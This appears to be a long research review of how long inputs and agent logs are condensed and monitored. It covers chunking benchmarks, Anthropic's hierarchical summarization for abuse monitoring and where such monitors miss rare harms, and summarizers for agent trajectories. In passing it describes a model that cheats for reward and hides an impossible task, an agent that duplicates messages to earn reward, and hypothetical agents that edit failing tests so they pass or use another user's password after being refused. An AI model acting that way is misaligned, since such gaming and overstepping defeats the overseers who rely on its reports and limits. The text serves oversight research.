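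Suppose the task is to find the second smallest number in a list split into two chunks, one containing 3, 4 and 20 and the other 7, 11 and 15. The right answer is 4. If each worker receives the original question, the workers return 4 and 11, and a manager that picks the second smallest of those answers 11. If each worker returns only its smallest number, the manager gets 3 and 7 and answers 7. The planner instead tells each worker to return its two smallest numbers, so the manager gets 3, 4, 7 and 11 and can find the 4. This works for any number of chunks, because a number among the two smallest overall must also be among the two smallest in its own chunk.

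The instruction for a chunk therefore has to cover what the merger will need, which may differ from what the user asked for. In the database example, a worker told to return every row count with its table name would have passed on both 12,480 and 12,466. But only someone who already suspected missing rows would think of that instruction. A reviewer who wants to know whether anything went wrong has no equivalent of "the two smallest numbers" to ask for. Asking for every number and every change would catch more errors, but the outputs would approach the length of the log.

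The planner's instructions are less helpful in the other examples. For summaries, it told workers to highlight "key points and themes", which is hardly more specific than the original request. For a multiple-choice question about how people plan to dress for a graduation, it told each worker to concentrate on a single answer option. A worker could then omit evidence in its chunk for the other options, although the manager has to compare all four.

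One remedy is to query each chunk more than once. According to *PARSER* (2026), most map-reduce pipelines fix the question for each chunk before reading any chunk, so they fail when one clue can be recognized only after another has been found. A coordinating model that had read "12466 rows imported" could go back and ask every worker how many rows the old table had, though something would still have to prompt it to check that number.

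### Scores on six tasks

Xu and colleagues tested six tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens, which they split into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The workers and the manager used the same model. The table shows the score from a single call alongside the lowest and highest scores across the seven chunk sizes, for the two models they tested with both a single call and chunks on every task.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, single call | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 3.1 70B, single call | Llama 3.1 70B, split |
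|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value that belongs to a key | 0.60 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.15 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Find the kth largest or smallest number | 0.11 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.09 | 0.39–0.57 |
| Answer open questions | 0.23 | 0.22–0.42 | 0.56 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Answer four-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.33–0.48 | 0.23 | 0.15–0.46 |
| Summarize a book | 0.13 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.28 |
| Name the masked speaker in a script | 0.19 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04–0.17 |

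The scores are accuracies, except for open questions (F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer) and summaries (ROUGE). Splitting helped most with looking up values and finding numbers, where a worker can return a short result that is certain to be enough. Llama 3.1 70B with 16,000-token chunks scored 0.57 at finding numbers, compared with 0.33 for a single call to the stronger GPT-4o. GPT-4o already looked up values perfectly at every length, so splitting could not improve its score on that task.

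Both models did worse at naming the masked speaker with chunking than with a single call, whatever the chunk size. Llama's score rose from 0.04 with the smallest chunks to 0.17 with the largest, compared with 0.18 for the single call. Recognizing the speaker depends on who talks to whom across the whole script, so this task is more like reviewing an agent's run than a value lookup is.

Results on the other tasks depended on the chunk size. On open questions, Llama beat its single-call score at only one of the seven sizes, 16,000 tokens. The top of each range can therefore make splitting look better than it would be in practice, because reaching that score requires finding the best size. Testing five documents per size did find it in this case, but testing three led to a choice of 2,000-token chunks, which scored 0.55, just below the single call.

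Another alternative was retrieval, which searches the text once and gives the model only the matching passages. It raised Llama's score on looking up values from 0.15 to 0.81, but with a keyword search, Llama's score on open questions fell from 0.56 to 0.14.

### How far current models have changed this

These models all date from 2024, but newer ones still read long inputs less accurately, though the size of the drop depends heavily on the task. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All of them did worse at the longer length, by a median of 10.4 percentage points, and most made up more answers about things the documents never mention.

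*ATLAS: All-round Testing of Long-context Abilities across Scales* (2026; unrelated to the interview study *Atlas*) tests 26 models on inputs of up to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lost about the same number of points each time the length doubled, a much gentler decline than Xu and colleagues assume. Past that length, the models diverged. Some lost only 5 to 15 more points by a million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.5 had already lost 12 more by 256,000.

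*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recall, where the text contains the answer, from state tracking, where the model has to work out the result of a long series of changes. At 512,000 tokens, frontier models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored near the maximum on recall, but their state-tracking scores varied widely. On three synthetic state-tracking tasks, such as following balls under swapped cups, they often did no better than simple baselines like guessing. Similarly, in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on several long-input tasks until the tasks became harder.

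Much of a reviewer's work on an agent log is tracking state, and two of the tasks in *LEAPS* test this with real code histories. In one, the model receives some files and a series of later edits and has to write out the final version of a few lines. In the other, it has to find two edits that are in the wrong order. The results may understate what a reviewing model can do, because Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the tasks with code.

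Poor state tracking doesn't always justify splitting the input, because a worker that starts in the middle does not know the state at that point. Splitting can still help if each worker is told to report how its chunk would change any possible starting state. For example, a worker that reads only swaps 501 to 1,000 can't tell where the ball is, but it can report where a ball starting under each cup would end up, and the manager can chain these results. An agent's edits to a database are harder to reduce to such a rule.

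The few direct comparisons with newer models show little benefit from independent chunks. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 817 questions about documents of 100 pages or more, supplied as images. It scored 0.193 with map-reduce and 0.204 with a single request. A single request scored 0.444 on shorter documents, so greater length or harder questions lowered the score by more than half, and splitting recovered none of the loss. The paper's explanation is that the merge step cannot restore evidence missing from every chunk's output.

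In *ChunkRank* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about the same with a single call as with chunks on questions that need one fact. On questions that combine several facts, it scored 55.1 with a single call and 34.6 with chunks. This gap is weak evidence about long inputs, because the documents averaged only 1,300 tokens and the experimenters deliberately cut them into pieces of 256. The pipeline also took the first non-empty answer from any chunk and never combined answers from different chunks.

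Letting the model decide what to read has worked much better. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) stored long inputs as files and let Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look through them with ordinary command-line tools, mostly keeping each context under 50,000 tokens. Compared with giving the models the full input, this changed Opus's scores on seven benchmarks by between −0.4 and +40 points and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's by 1 to 31 points. The amount the models read hardly grew as documents got longer. Unlike the single search Xu and colleagues tried, this method lets a model search again based on what it has just found.

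*Recursive Language Models* (2025) takes a related approach, in which the model writes code to inspect the input, cut it up and call itself on the pieces. GPT-5 alone got much worse as inputs grew from 8,000 to a million tokens, while the recursive version still performed well, even on inputs too long for GPT-5's context window.

The case for cutting a text into equal chunks and reading each one blind is therefore weaker, at least where the text fits into the window and the question is known. A log of 10 million characters must still be divided somehow. The benchmarks that favour selective reading also supply a question, and a reviewer with only a question as general as "did anything go wrong?" has less to search for. An agent reading selectively could miss step 38 of the database move as easily as a summary could omit it. A later section covers more direct evidence from tests in which models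 read whole logs of failed agent runs.

Belcak and colleagues also tested agents that repeatedly replace their history with a short summary. On six benchmarks of long tasks, accuracy was at most about six points higher or lower than with the full history. But finishing a task requires less of the history than reviewing the task does, and Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that each new summary loses more information. They propose keeping the complete record outside the context, with a tool for looking things up in it.

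### Structured chunk outputs in LLM×MapReduce

When a pipeline has to split its input, the form of the chunk outputs can matter more than the choice of model. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) designed *LLM×MapReduce* to handle evidence that makes sense only together with evidence from another chunk, and chunks that give contradictory answers.

Each worker fills in four fields:

- the facts in the chunk that bear on the question
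- the reasoning from those facts to an answer
- the answer, or "no information", in which case later stages ignore the chunk
- a confidence score out of 5

If the outputs are too long for one merge, an intermediate stage compresses groups of them but keeps the same four fields. The facts and the reasoning are meant to handle dependence between chunks, since the merging model can combine facts that no single worker could interpret. The confidence scores are meant to help resolve conflicts between chunks. Because workers might use the scale differently, they all receive the same scored examples. In one, the text says that Jerry is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. "Jerry can swim" gets 5 points, "Jerry will become an athlete" gets 3.5 and "Jerry can play chess" gets 0.

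Zhou and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks from InfiniteBench, a benchmark whose inputs average over 100,000 tokens. Llama 3 70B, which has a context window of only 8,000 tokens, averaged 68.7 with the method, while GPT-4 averaged 57.3 without it. The same Llama model scored 53.8 with LongAgent, in which a leader model sends questions to the models that read the chunks, and only 16.0 with Chain-of-Agents, which passes a running summary from chunk to chunk.

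The comparison for Qwen2 72B is cleaner because the same model was tested with and without the method. Its average score rose from 54.7 when reading the input directly to 66.0 with the method. About two thirds of that gain came from looking up values, where its score rose from 29 to 98.8. Its score rose by half a point on summaries and fell by five on finding numbers. It doubled its score at identifying speakers in dialogue, from 23 to 46.5, although Xu and colleagues found that splitting hurt on a task from the same benchmark. The two results used different models and scoring, but they suggest that the limit in the "silo" regime depends on the chunk format as well as the task.

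Most of the benefit seems to come from the structured format. Llama's average on the English tasks fell from 41.2 to 39.2 when Zhou and colleagues removed the shared confidence examples, and to 25.9 when they also removed the structured format.

For an agent log, the field for facts would be more useful than the confidence scores because it can hold both row counts. "The old table had 12,480 rows" and "the import loaded 12,466" both come straight from the log, so both would deserve a 5. Neither is wrong, and a merge step should report the conflict instead of choosing one count. The scores could help with the claim that the row-count test was out of date, which is inferred from the agent's edit and should get a middling score at most.

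### Grouping chunks by topic in ToM

*ToM* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies map-reduce to a tree of topics. A small model first breaks each chunk into headings and subheadings, each with a summary and the original text. A program groups the top headings from all chunks by similarity of meaning, a larger model writes a summary for each group, and the grouping repeats until only a few nodes remain. The model then reasons from the bottom of the tree upwards, passing on key facts, reasoning, an answer and a confidence score at every node, much as in LLM×MapReduce. Unlike in LLM×MapReduce, passages far apart in the text can share a parent if they are about the same thing.

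On InfiniteBench questions about texts averaging around 190,000 tokens, GPT-4o gave these results:

| Method | Open questions (F1) | Multiple choice (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 13.5 | 45 |
| Retrieval of five chunks | 26.0 | 65 |
| LongAgent | 38.0 | 72 |
| ToM | 41.2 | 85 |

The single call is a weak baseline here because Guo and colleagues cut off any text that exceeded the model's window, and GPT-4o's 128,000-token window holds only about two thirds of an average text. LongAgent is a fairer comparison. ToM scores 3.2 points higher than LongAgent on open questions (the paper's text gives 12, which does not match its table) and 13 points higher on multiple choice, with 100 questions in each set.

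Removing the upper levels of the tree lowered the two scores by 2 and 6 points, and removing the confidence scores lowered each by about 7 points. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because Guo and colleagues label this a test of DeepSeek-V3, but most of the scores they list for the complete system match GPT-4o's.

In the database move, a tree of topics would probably put the count of the old orders table and the import into the new one under the same parent, so the two numbers would appear together early. But like any summary organized by topic, the tree would lose the order of events unless every node carried its step numbers. ToM also searches for the chunks most relevant to the question before it builds the tree, to save computation. Guo and colleagues warn that this search can leave out intermediate information that a chain of reasoning needs. If a reviewer doesn't yet know what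 went wrong, the search could discard step 38.

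## Summaries of summaries over many agent runs: computer-use monitoring and a training study

The experiments covered so far each condense one long text. A company that offers an agent to thousands of customers has many separate records, and some kinds of misuse are visible only when someone compares them. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it launched computer use, a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer, for example by clicking buttons on a website. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the system the company built to watch for abuse.

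Monitoring usually relies on classifiers, models that score each interaction for particular kinds of harm. A program then combines the scores into a figure such as a user's violation rate. This works badly for click fraud. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The two requests can be identical, so a classifier should give them the same score, and averaging such scores won't distinguish the two users. The fraud appears in the pattern across interactions, perhaps as the same click on the same advertisement in hundreds of them.

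Classifiers also tend to find only the harms that their developers trained them to find. People could look for new harms by reading unflagged traffic, but Sumers and colleagues say this raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of a modern AI service.

### From one interaction to a report on a user

The first level of the system summarizes each interaction, which consists of a prompt and Claude's response. An interaction can contain up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and its summary has a few hundred tokens of text. The summary follows a fixed structure that covers the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the exact instructions secret to make the summarizing model harder to attack.

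The second level combines hundreds of these summaries, typically all from one user, into a usage report. The report breaks activity down by type, analyzes potential harms and cites representative interactions. For example, 300 interactions averaging 200,000 tokens each would total 60 million tokens, but their summaries, at 400 tokens each, would total 120,000, which many models can read in one call.

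The report also assigns the activity to a tier of harm, using definitions and examples in the instructions, and the tier determines which reports reach human reviewers. The instructions tell the model to flag overtly harmful usage even if no definition covers it. In one case the system flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors and components, which the specification didn't mention. If reviewers confirm a violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user. Apart from known testers' activity, the most harmful behaviour the team had found by early 2025 was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

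This design suits click fraud because the evidence recurs in every interaction. If one summary in ten left out which button Claude clicked, the other nine would still reveal the pattern, so the compounding omissions that damage book summaries do less harm here. A user with 299 innocent interactions and one dangerous one is a harder case, because the evidence passes through only one summary and can be lost in a reduction of several hundred to one.

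### What the quality figures measure

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared interaction summaries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), a model from October 2024, with the original prompts and responses from internal tests and real usage. They rated each summary for accuracy (no invented content) and completeness (nothing important left out). The grades were "Yes", "Mostly" (minor deficiencies), "Partially" (major deficiencies) and "No" (misleading content or critical gaps). They rated 96 percent of the summaries "Mostly" or better for accuracy and 98 percent for completeness.

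These scores are high, but Sumers and colleagues count a summary as good enough if it supports a decision about harm. By that standard, a summary of the database move could leave out both row counts and still be complete, because losing 14 orders does not help the user commit fraud. A team that wants to find an agent's mistakes would have to repeat the test and ask the raters a different question.

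The 98 percent also depends on how many of the rated interactions were harmful. If 2 percent were harmful, a summarizer could omit the harmful part every time and still score 98 percent. The sample included deliberate attacks by internal testers, so its share of harmful interactions was probably higher than in ordinary traffic. Sumers and colleagues don't report the sample size or separate scores for harmful and harmless interactions.

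At the measured error rates, about 12 of every 300 interaction summaries would have serious inaccuracies and six would have serious gaps. These errors would matter little for detecting a click farm, but one of the six summaries with gaps could omit the only dangerous request a user ever made.

### Users the monitor never flagged

A usage report is harder to check, because it makes more abstract inferences and no person can read everything behind it. Reviewers therefore read the report first and, if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, read the interactions it cited and a random sample of prompts. Sumers and colleagues call the reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" but publish no figures for this level. They also measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against the reviewers' judgments, and revised the instructions to improve both.

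The random sample is useful because a model chooses the citations and could pick the few interactions that support its summary. The sample is more likely to reveal common behaviour than rare behaviour. If half of a user's 300 interactions are part of a click farm, ten random ones will almost certainly include some. If only three of the 300 are harmful, ten random ones have about a 10 percent chance of including any.

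Reviewers took these steps only after a report had already made them suspicious, so the procedure is much better at catching false alarms than missed cases. If the summaries leave out the harm, the report looks harmless, the reviewer stops there, and the human judgment agrees with the model's. Recall measured against such judgments shows whether the model classified its own reports correctly, but not how many harmful users had harmless-looking reports.

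Checking random unflagged users would give a better estimate, but it takes a lot of reading when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users are abusing the service and the monitor finds 80 of them. If staff then examined 500 random unflagged users in full, they would find none of the remaining 20 about nine times in ten. They would also be reading the records of 500 people whom nobody suspects, which the system was meant to avoid. Testers who stage abuse provide known cases without invading anyone's privacy, but only for the kinds of abuse they think of.

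Each later filter can also lose cases. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that the share of staged attacks a monitor flags does not show how many pass the later filters and reach a person.

### Later uses at Anthropic

Six months later, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) listed hierarchical summarization among the company's regular tools and said it now also covered potentially harmful cyber use. Its example was automated influence operations, where each post may look ordinary, as each click may in click fraud. The article gave no new figures on quality.

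Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used a related approach in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, although they don't call it hierarchical summarization. They summarized the activity on each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber use, then extracted the attack techniques from the summaries. This yielded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques in a standard catalogue.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (r = 0.27). The most dangerous group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's higher risk to its use of an AI agent to chain the techniques together with little human involvement. A list of techniques omits these links, as does a summary organized by topic. The analysis covers only banned accounts with enough detail to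 classify, so it provides no evidence about recall.

### A training run condensed into 14 hypotheses

Developers also need to look across many runs when they train a model. In the system card for Claude 4, a report on the models' behaviour and safety, Anthropic says it reviewed a sample of training behaviour with two analysis tools, Clio and Docent. The company found attempts to earn reward by cheating, and cases where the model worked out that a task was impossible but hid this and submitted a plausible answer.

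Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Anthropic's two-level method to study how an agent changes during training. They trained an open model, Qwen3-235B, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. After each batch of 128 games, an algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring play more likely. They studied 6,400 trajectories from two training runs of 25 batches each, one in which the model improved and one in which it did not.

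The pipeline condenses 36 trajectories from each batch in three stages. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the summaries in the first two, and Claude Opus 4.5 proposes hypotheses in the third.

| Stage | Input (tokens) | Output | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trajectory | about 50,000 | about 10,000 tokens | 5 to 1 |
| One batch | 36 × 10,000 = 360,000 | about 10,000 tokens | 36 to 1 |
| All 50 batches | 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 | 14 short hypotheses | at least several hundred to 1 |

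By these figures, 90 million tokens of game records become 18 million after the first stage and 500,000 after the second. The third stage shrinks the text most, but it answers a question and isn't meant to preserve the rest of the information.

Of the summary stages, the second is the most likely to lose detail. The first allows 10,000 tokens per game, enough for a full timeline. The second allows an average of 278 tokens per game, or about 200 words, and may leave out a game that resembles the others. The instructions for this stage are to report common patterns, emergent behaviours and what separated the best games from the worst. An unusual event in an average game is unlikely to fit any of these categories.

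In the study, the model earned a small reward for each message it sent to another player, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began duplicating entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. The first-stage instructions ask for the exact text of every message and diary entry, so both kinds of duplicate should appear in a game's timeline. But at 278 tokens per game, there is hardly room to quote two identical diary entries, and the summarizing model would have to detect the repetition and treat it as important. Yan and colleagues found the duplication through a different method, described below.

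Sampling removes more than either summary stage, at least for rare events. The pipeline reads 36 of the 128 games in a batch, so something that happens in only one game has a 28 percent chance of being in the sample. Anthropic does not describe a sampling step. Its system compresses most at the first level, where a summary of a few hundred tokens may replace an interaction of 200,000. That is also the level where Anthropic measured summary quality. Yan and colleagues did not rate their summaries against the game records, and tested only the final hypotheses.

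### Why the batches stay in order

With Anthropic's method, the final model could read game summaries in any grouping. Yan and colleagues added the batch stage, and kept each batch's number, because they study change over time. Suppose the agent issues ultimatums in 30 percent of early games and 70 percent of late ones. A summary of games from the whole run would give a rate of about half, while separate summaries in order would show the increase.

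Grouping by batch loses little information for this purpose, since all the games in a batch come from the same version of the model. Anthropic's grouping by user is similar in that both methods merge records that should be alike and keep apart those the reader wants to compare. Merging across users would make a click farm hard to distinguish from the general traffic, and merging across batches would hide what the model learned.

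### How the hypotheses fared

The study compares the summaries with a method based on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable pattern in the text, such as royal titles. Yan and colleagues ran a separate model, Gemma 3, on the unsummarized trajectories in overlapping spans of 1,024 tokens and looked for features that became more or less active as training went on. They also had a language model combine related features into "meta-features".

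Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method produced each one. They judged whether each hypothesis was helpful, meaning they would want to explore it further, and whether it was clear enough to apply to new examples.

A second test measured whether a hypothesis helped language models tell early play from late play. Three models each received two 250-token passages, one from the first five batches and one from the last five, and picked the later one, with and without the hypothesis. A hypothesis passed if it improved their accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

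| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated clear | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Meta-features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 (90%) |

Experts liked the hypotheses generated from summaries most, but judges could use them least. The test doesn't establish that these hypotheses were plausible inventions, because, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, its short passages put them at a particular disadvantage. One hypothesis was that the agent increasingly proposes pacts while secretly planning to attack the same players. The proposal and the plan can be thousands of tokens apart, while a test passage contains 0.5% of a game. A feature such as the use of imperial titles fits easily into 250 tokens.

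The choice of passages may also have helped some hypotheses. For hypotheses that a behaviour increases, the late passage came from examples of that behaviour, while the early one was random. A judge who believed the hypothesis could then pick the right passage even if the behaviour was just as common early in training. With two random passages, the average gain in accuracy hardly changed, at 8.3 percentage points for summaries and 7.0 for features, but the paper gives no separate result for meta-features. Summaries and single features also appear much closer in these averages than in the pass rates.

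People also found the task difficult. In a study with 32 volunteers and 18 of the hypotheses, participants were right 48 percent of the time without a hypothesis, about the same as guessing. Of the six hypotheses from summaries, only the one about a growing focus on attacking Germany helped, raising accuracy to 89 percent. The other five lowered it, and nobody answered correctly with the hypothesis that the agent struggles less with its tools over time. Seven of the 12 feature-based hypotheses helped. The study collected 277 responses, about 15 per hypothesis, so the individual results are rough. A feature-based hypothesis about tool errors also lowered accuracy, so short passages may be a poor guide to trouble with tools, whichever method produced the hypothesis.

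In another experiment, Yan and colleagues added ten of the learned behaviours to the instructions of an untrained model playing France, and its average score rose by 14 percent. They credit all ten to meta-features, although two, the focus on Germany and calculated risk-taking, match hypotheses they list from the summaries. They report t = 2.91 for the improvement, with ten games in each condition, but if the spreads they give are standard deviations, t is about 2.1, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

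The summaries showed broad strategies, such as alliances against Germany, while the features captured small habits of language that the summaries mostly missed. Such habits can affect whether training succeeds. The unsuccessful training run failed partly because the model never learned to use the tool that ends a phase of the game. The feature for that tool distinguished the two runs starting at batch 6, three batches before their scores diverged.

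### Following a citation back to the source

Both pipelines attach citations to their second-level summaries, so readers can go back to the original records. A reviewer at Anthropic can open the cited interactions and check whether they support the report. In the Diplomacy study, each citation contains a game identifier and a short quotation. The researchers also had a model find passages in the raw records to illustrate each final hypothesis and used these passages in the tests with judges.

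Unlike a bare reference, a quotation lets a program search the source for the exact words, which catches invented quotations with almost no effort. But this works only if the words come from the original record, and the batch summaries in the Diplomacy study quote the game summaries. The text of messages and diary entries should be traceable to the original record, since the first stage is supposed to copy it exactly. Anything else in a game summary is the summarizing model's own wording. If that wording is wrong, the batch summary can quote it exactly and the citation will still appear correct.

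A genuine quotation may also fail to support the claim it is cited for. A report that an agent "increasingly deceives its allies" might cite one real lie, which shows only that the agent lied once. To check the trend, a reader would have to count such lies in randomly chosen games from early and late batches.

Citations, like the source passages added to book merges, help little with omissions. In the database example, a citation for "all tests pass" would take the reader to step 298, where the tests do pass, not to the import or the test edit. Anthropic's reviewers read random prompts as well as the cited ones, which gives them some chance of finding what the report left out.

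### Patterns between runs, order within them

A pipeline that merges summaries across runs can find patterns that no review of a single run would reveal. If a company had its agent carry out 36 database migrations, a merged summary might show that in 20 of them the agent edited a failing test to make it pass. One such edit could be a reasonable correction, but 20 would suggest a habit and give the company reason to change the agent's instructions or permissions.

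The same summary would probably not show whether the agent made each edit before or after deleting the old table. The first stage of the Diplomacy pipeline preserves order within a game by writing one entry for each phase. The second stage groups what it keeps by pattern, so only the order of the batches reliably reaches the final model. Anthropic's interaction summaries record intent and outcomes, which can both be described without the steps between them. Neither method traces messages from one agent to another, which becomes important when agents work together.

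Losing the sequence of steps is acceptable when the question is whether a user runs a click farm or whether a model becomes more aggressive with training. But an engineer would need the steps of a run in sequence to find out why one of the 36 moves lost its orders. The merged summary can help the engineer choose which run to open if it contains some trace of the lost orders.

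## Step-by-step records, and the questions they can still answer

Per-step extraction gives an engineer the steps of a run in order, but it usually happens before anyone knows what the engineer will ask. The extracted entries are more useful if the engineer can answer more of those later questions from them.

### A summarizer that keeps the step numbers

Fan, Li and colleagues describe such a summarizer in *CyberEvolver* (2026). Their system lets an agent attempt a security task, then has a model revise the agent's instructions and tools after each failure. That model needs an account of the failed attempt, and the logs are often too long for a single call. The summarizer's algorithm has 13 lines:

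- Line 1 parses the log into numbered steps, each with the agent's reasoning, its action and the raw observation. This keeps every action together with its result.
- Lines 2 to 4 cut the steps into chunks of fixed size, 10 steps in the paper. The small chunks are meant to reduce omissions, because a model that summarizes a long trajectory in one pass tends to lose important details.
- Line 5 gives each chunk a preview of the reasoning and observations in the chunk before it. This helps with causes that lie just across a boundary.
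- Lines 6 and 7 store each chunk with its preview and its first and last step numbers. The prompt forbids the model to cover steps outside that range, which prevents duplicates.
- Line 8 sends all the chunks to a model in parallel. For every step, the model returns the step number, shortened reasoning and a shortened observation. Because no call depends on another call's output, a mistake in one chunk can't spread to the next.
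- Line 9 merges the results by step number and inserts a placeholder for any step the model skipped. This preserves the order and makes a missing step visible.
- Lines 10 to 12 look for observations that the model marked as too important or too structured to shorten, and add the raw text from the log. This protects exact values.
- Line 13 returns the finished list.

A program does everything except line 8, so each detail passes through only one model call. No later call rewrites the summaries or merges them, a step that could combine true summaries into a false sentence. But the summary grows with the run. At 150 tokens a step, the summary of a 30-step run is 4,500 tokens long, while that of a 10,000-step run is 1.5 million and would itself need condensing. The single-agent systems in the paper's comparisons had at most 30 steps.

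Line 9 detects a missing step but not a detail missing from a step's entry. If the entry for the database import left out the row count, it would still look complete. Lines 10 to 12 would restore the count only if the model had marked that observation, and the paper allows at most three restored observations per trajectory. Three may be enough for a trajectory of 30 steps but are unlikely to be enough for one of 300.

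The paper gives conflicting accounts of two parts of the design. In the main text, each chunk receives the summary of the previous one, but in the algorithm, each chunk receives a preview taken from the raw steps, and the chunks are processed in parallel. A summary passed from chunk to chunk could carry both facts and errors further than 10 steps. The summarizer also preserves actions exactly in the main text but discards them in the appendix, on the grounds that the same text recurs in the agent's source files. Someone reviewing the run would need the actions, since an agent's reasoning can misdescribe what it did, but a program could easily restore them using the step number on each entry.

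The prompt instructs the model to write first-person reasoning that explains why the agent took each step. This should preserve causes that an ordinary summary loses, but the model may also supply a reason where the agent gave none. A reader could not tell these reasons from the agent's own without opening the log. Fan and colleagues ran three ablations (tests that remove one component at a time), but these targeted other parts of the system. The closest removed the structured diagnosis that a model writes from the summary. This lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points, but it doesn't show how much of a run the summaries preserve.

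### A record written for the next attempt

The reader of the record also affects what it should contain. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DENSE*, extract advice from a finished run for an agent that will attempt the same task again, without telling the extracting model whether the run succeeded. The method groups consecutive steps into subtasks, and those into larger subtasks, until it has a tree covering the whole run. For each subtask, a model fills in nine fields, including these:

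- a summary of the shortest path that worked
- key values that a later step verified
- dead ends, meaning failed approaches worth avoiding
- open issues, including results that the agent never verified
- critical order, meaning what must happen before a step that can't be undone, such as overwriting a file

Some of these fields address losses described earlier. An unverified result belongs under open issues, whereas an ordinary summary might report it as fact. The critical-order field keeps the sequence of steps where it matters most. The prompt also forbids shortening the path by omitting a check that supports the result, because an agent that skips verification "will silently ship a wrong result".

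The summary leaves out failed attempts, however. If the agent tried tools A, B and C before D worked, the summary mentions only D. This suits an agent that needs to skip the search, and the method works well for that purpose. Liu and colleagues tested it on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three runs per task (DeepSeek attempted only 81 tasks). Each retry started in a fresh environment. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

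| Agent model | First attempt | Retry with the raw log | Retry with DENSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 44.6 | 38.6 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.4 | 63.8 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.5 | 72.3 | 75.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.3 | 46.1 | 50.9 |

The extracted record helped more than the raw log with all four models. For MiniMax, part of the gap has little to do with the information in the record. With the raw log, the model failed 36 times where it had succeeded before, and in 27 of those runs it never used a tool, possibly because it treated the old log as evidence that the work was already done.

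The benefit of the elaborate structure is less certain. With GPT-5.5, a plain one-call summary of the whole trajectory led to a pass rate of 72.7 percent, three points below the full method, or a difference of eight runs out of 267. The tree of subtasks without the later clean-up stages did no better than the plain summary, at 72.3 percent.

An auditor needs different information from the record. Suppose an agent tries to read a protected file and is refused, tries again with another user's password, and then finds the same data in a public folder. The summary would report that the agent read the data from the public folder. The dead ends might include "direct access fails, permission denied", which is useful advice for a retry. An auditor would want to know about the use of the other user's password, how often the agent tried it, and whether it had reason to think this was allowed, but the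 prompt doesn't include instructions to record any of these details.

Several other rules that help with a retry could mislead an auditor. When two subtasks report conflicting values, the model must keep the later verified one and mark the other as a dead end. In the database example, the model could mark the correct row count as a dead end, because the agent changed the test to accept the wrong one. The method closes an open issue when a later step provides evidence of recovery, and a test the agent had edited could count as evidence if it passed. A program checks that the cited step exists, but not that it supports the claim. The final report shortens completed subtasks and expands unfinished ones, so a subtask that the model wrongly judged complete gets the least space.

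These are inferences from the prompts, because Liu and colleagues tested only retries. Their design could also help an auditor, because it keeps every original action and observation in an index behind the report. Rules mark certain actions, including file edits and test runs, so that their original text remains available even if the model didn't choose them. A report for auditors could draw on the same index, listing failed attempts in order and expanding completed subtasks.

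### Asking questions of a compressed trajectory

The retry experiments measure whether a record helps an agent, which only indirectly shows what the record still contains. *AMA-Bench* tests this more directly. A memory system reads a whole trajectory once and stores what it selects. A model then answers questions using only what it can retrieve from that store. The system doesn't see the questions beforehand, so it is in the same position as a pipeline that condenses a log before anyone has reviewed it.

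The main set consists of 208 trajectories from six kinds of task: database queries, software engineering, web browsing, games, simulated household tasks, and research questions that require several tools. They average 73 steps and 57,500 tokens, but the range is wide. The database runs average 6,000 tokens and the research runs 289,000, with one close to a million. Graduate-level annotators wrote 12 questions per trajectory, 2,496 in all, and a second annotator checked each set. The questions are of four types:

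| Type | What it asks about | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | the time and order of events | 839 | At which step did the page title first change, and which action caused it? |
| Causal inference | preconditions and dependencies | 596 | Why did a keyword search fail to reproduce the site's own ranking? |
| State updating | changes in a value or object | 647 | How did the number of users found change between steps 14 and 21? |
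| State abstraction | patterns over many steps | 414 | Which loop near the end was redundant, and why? |

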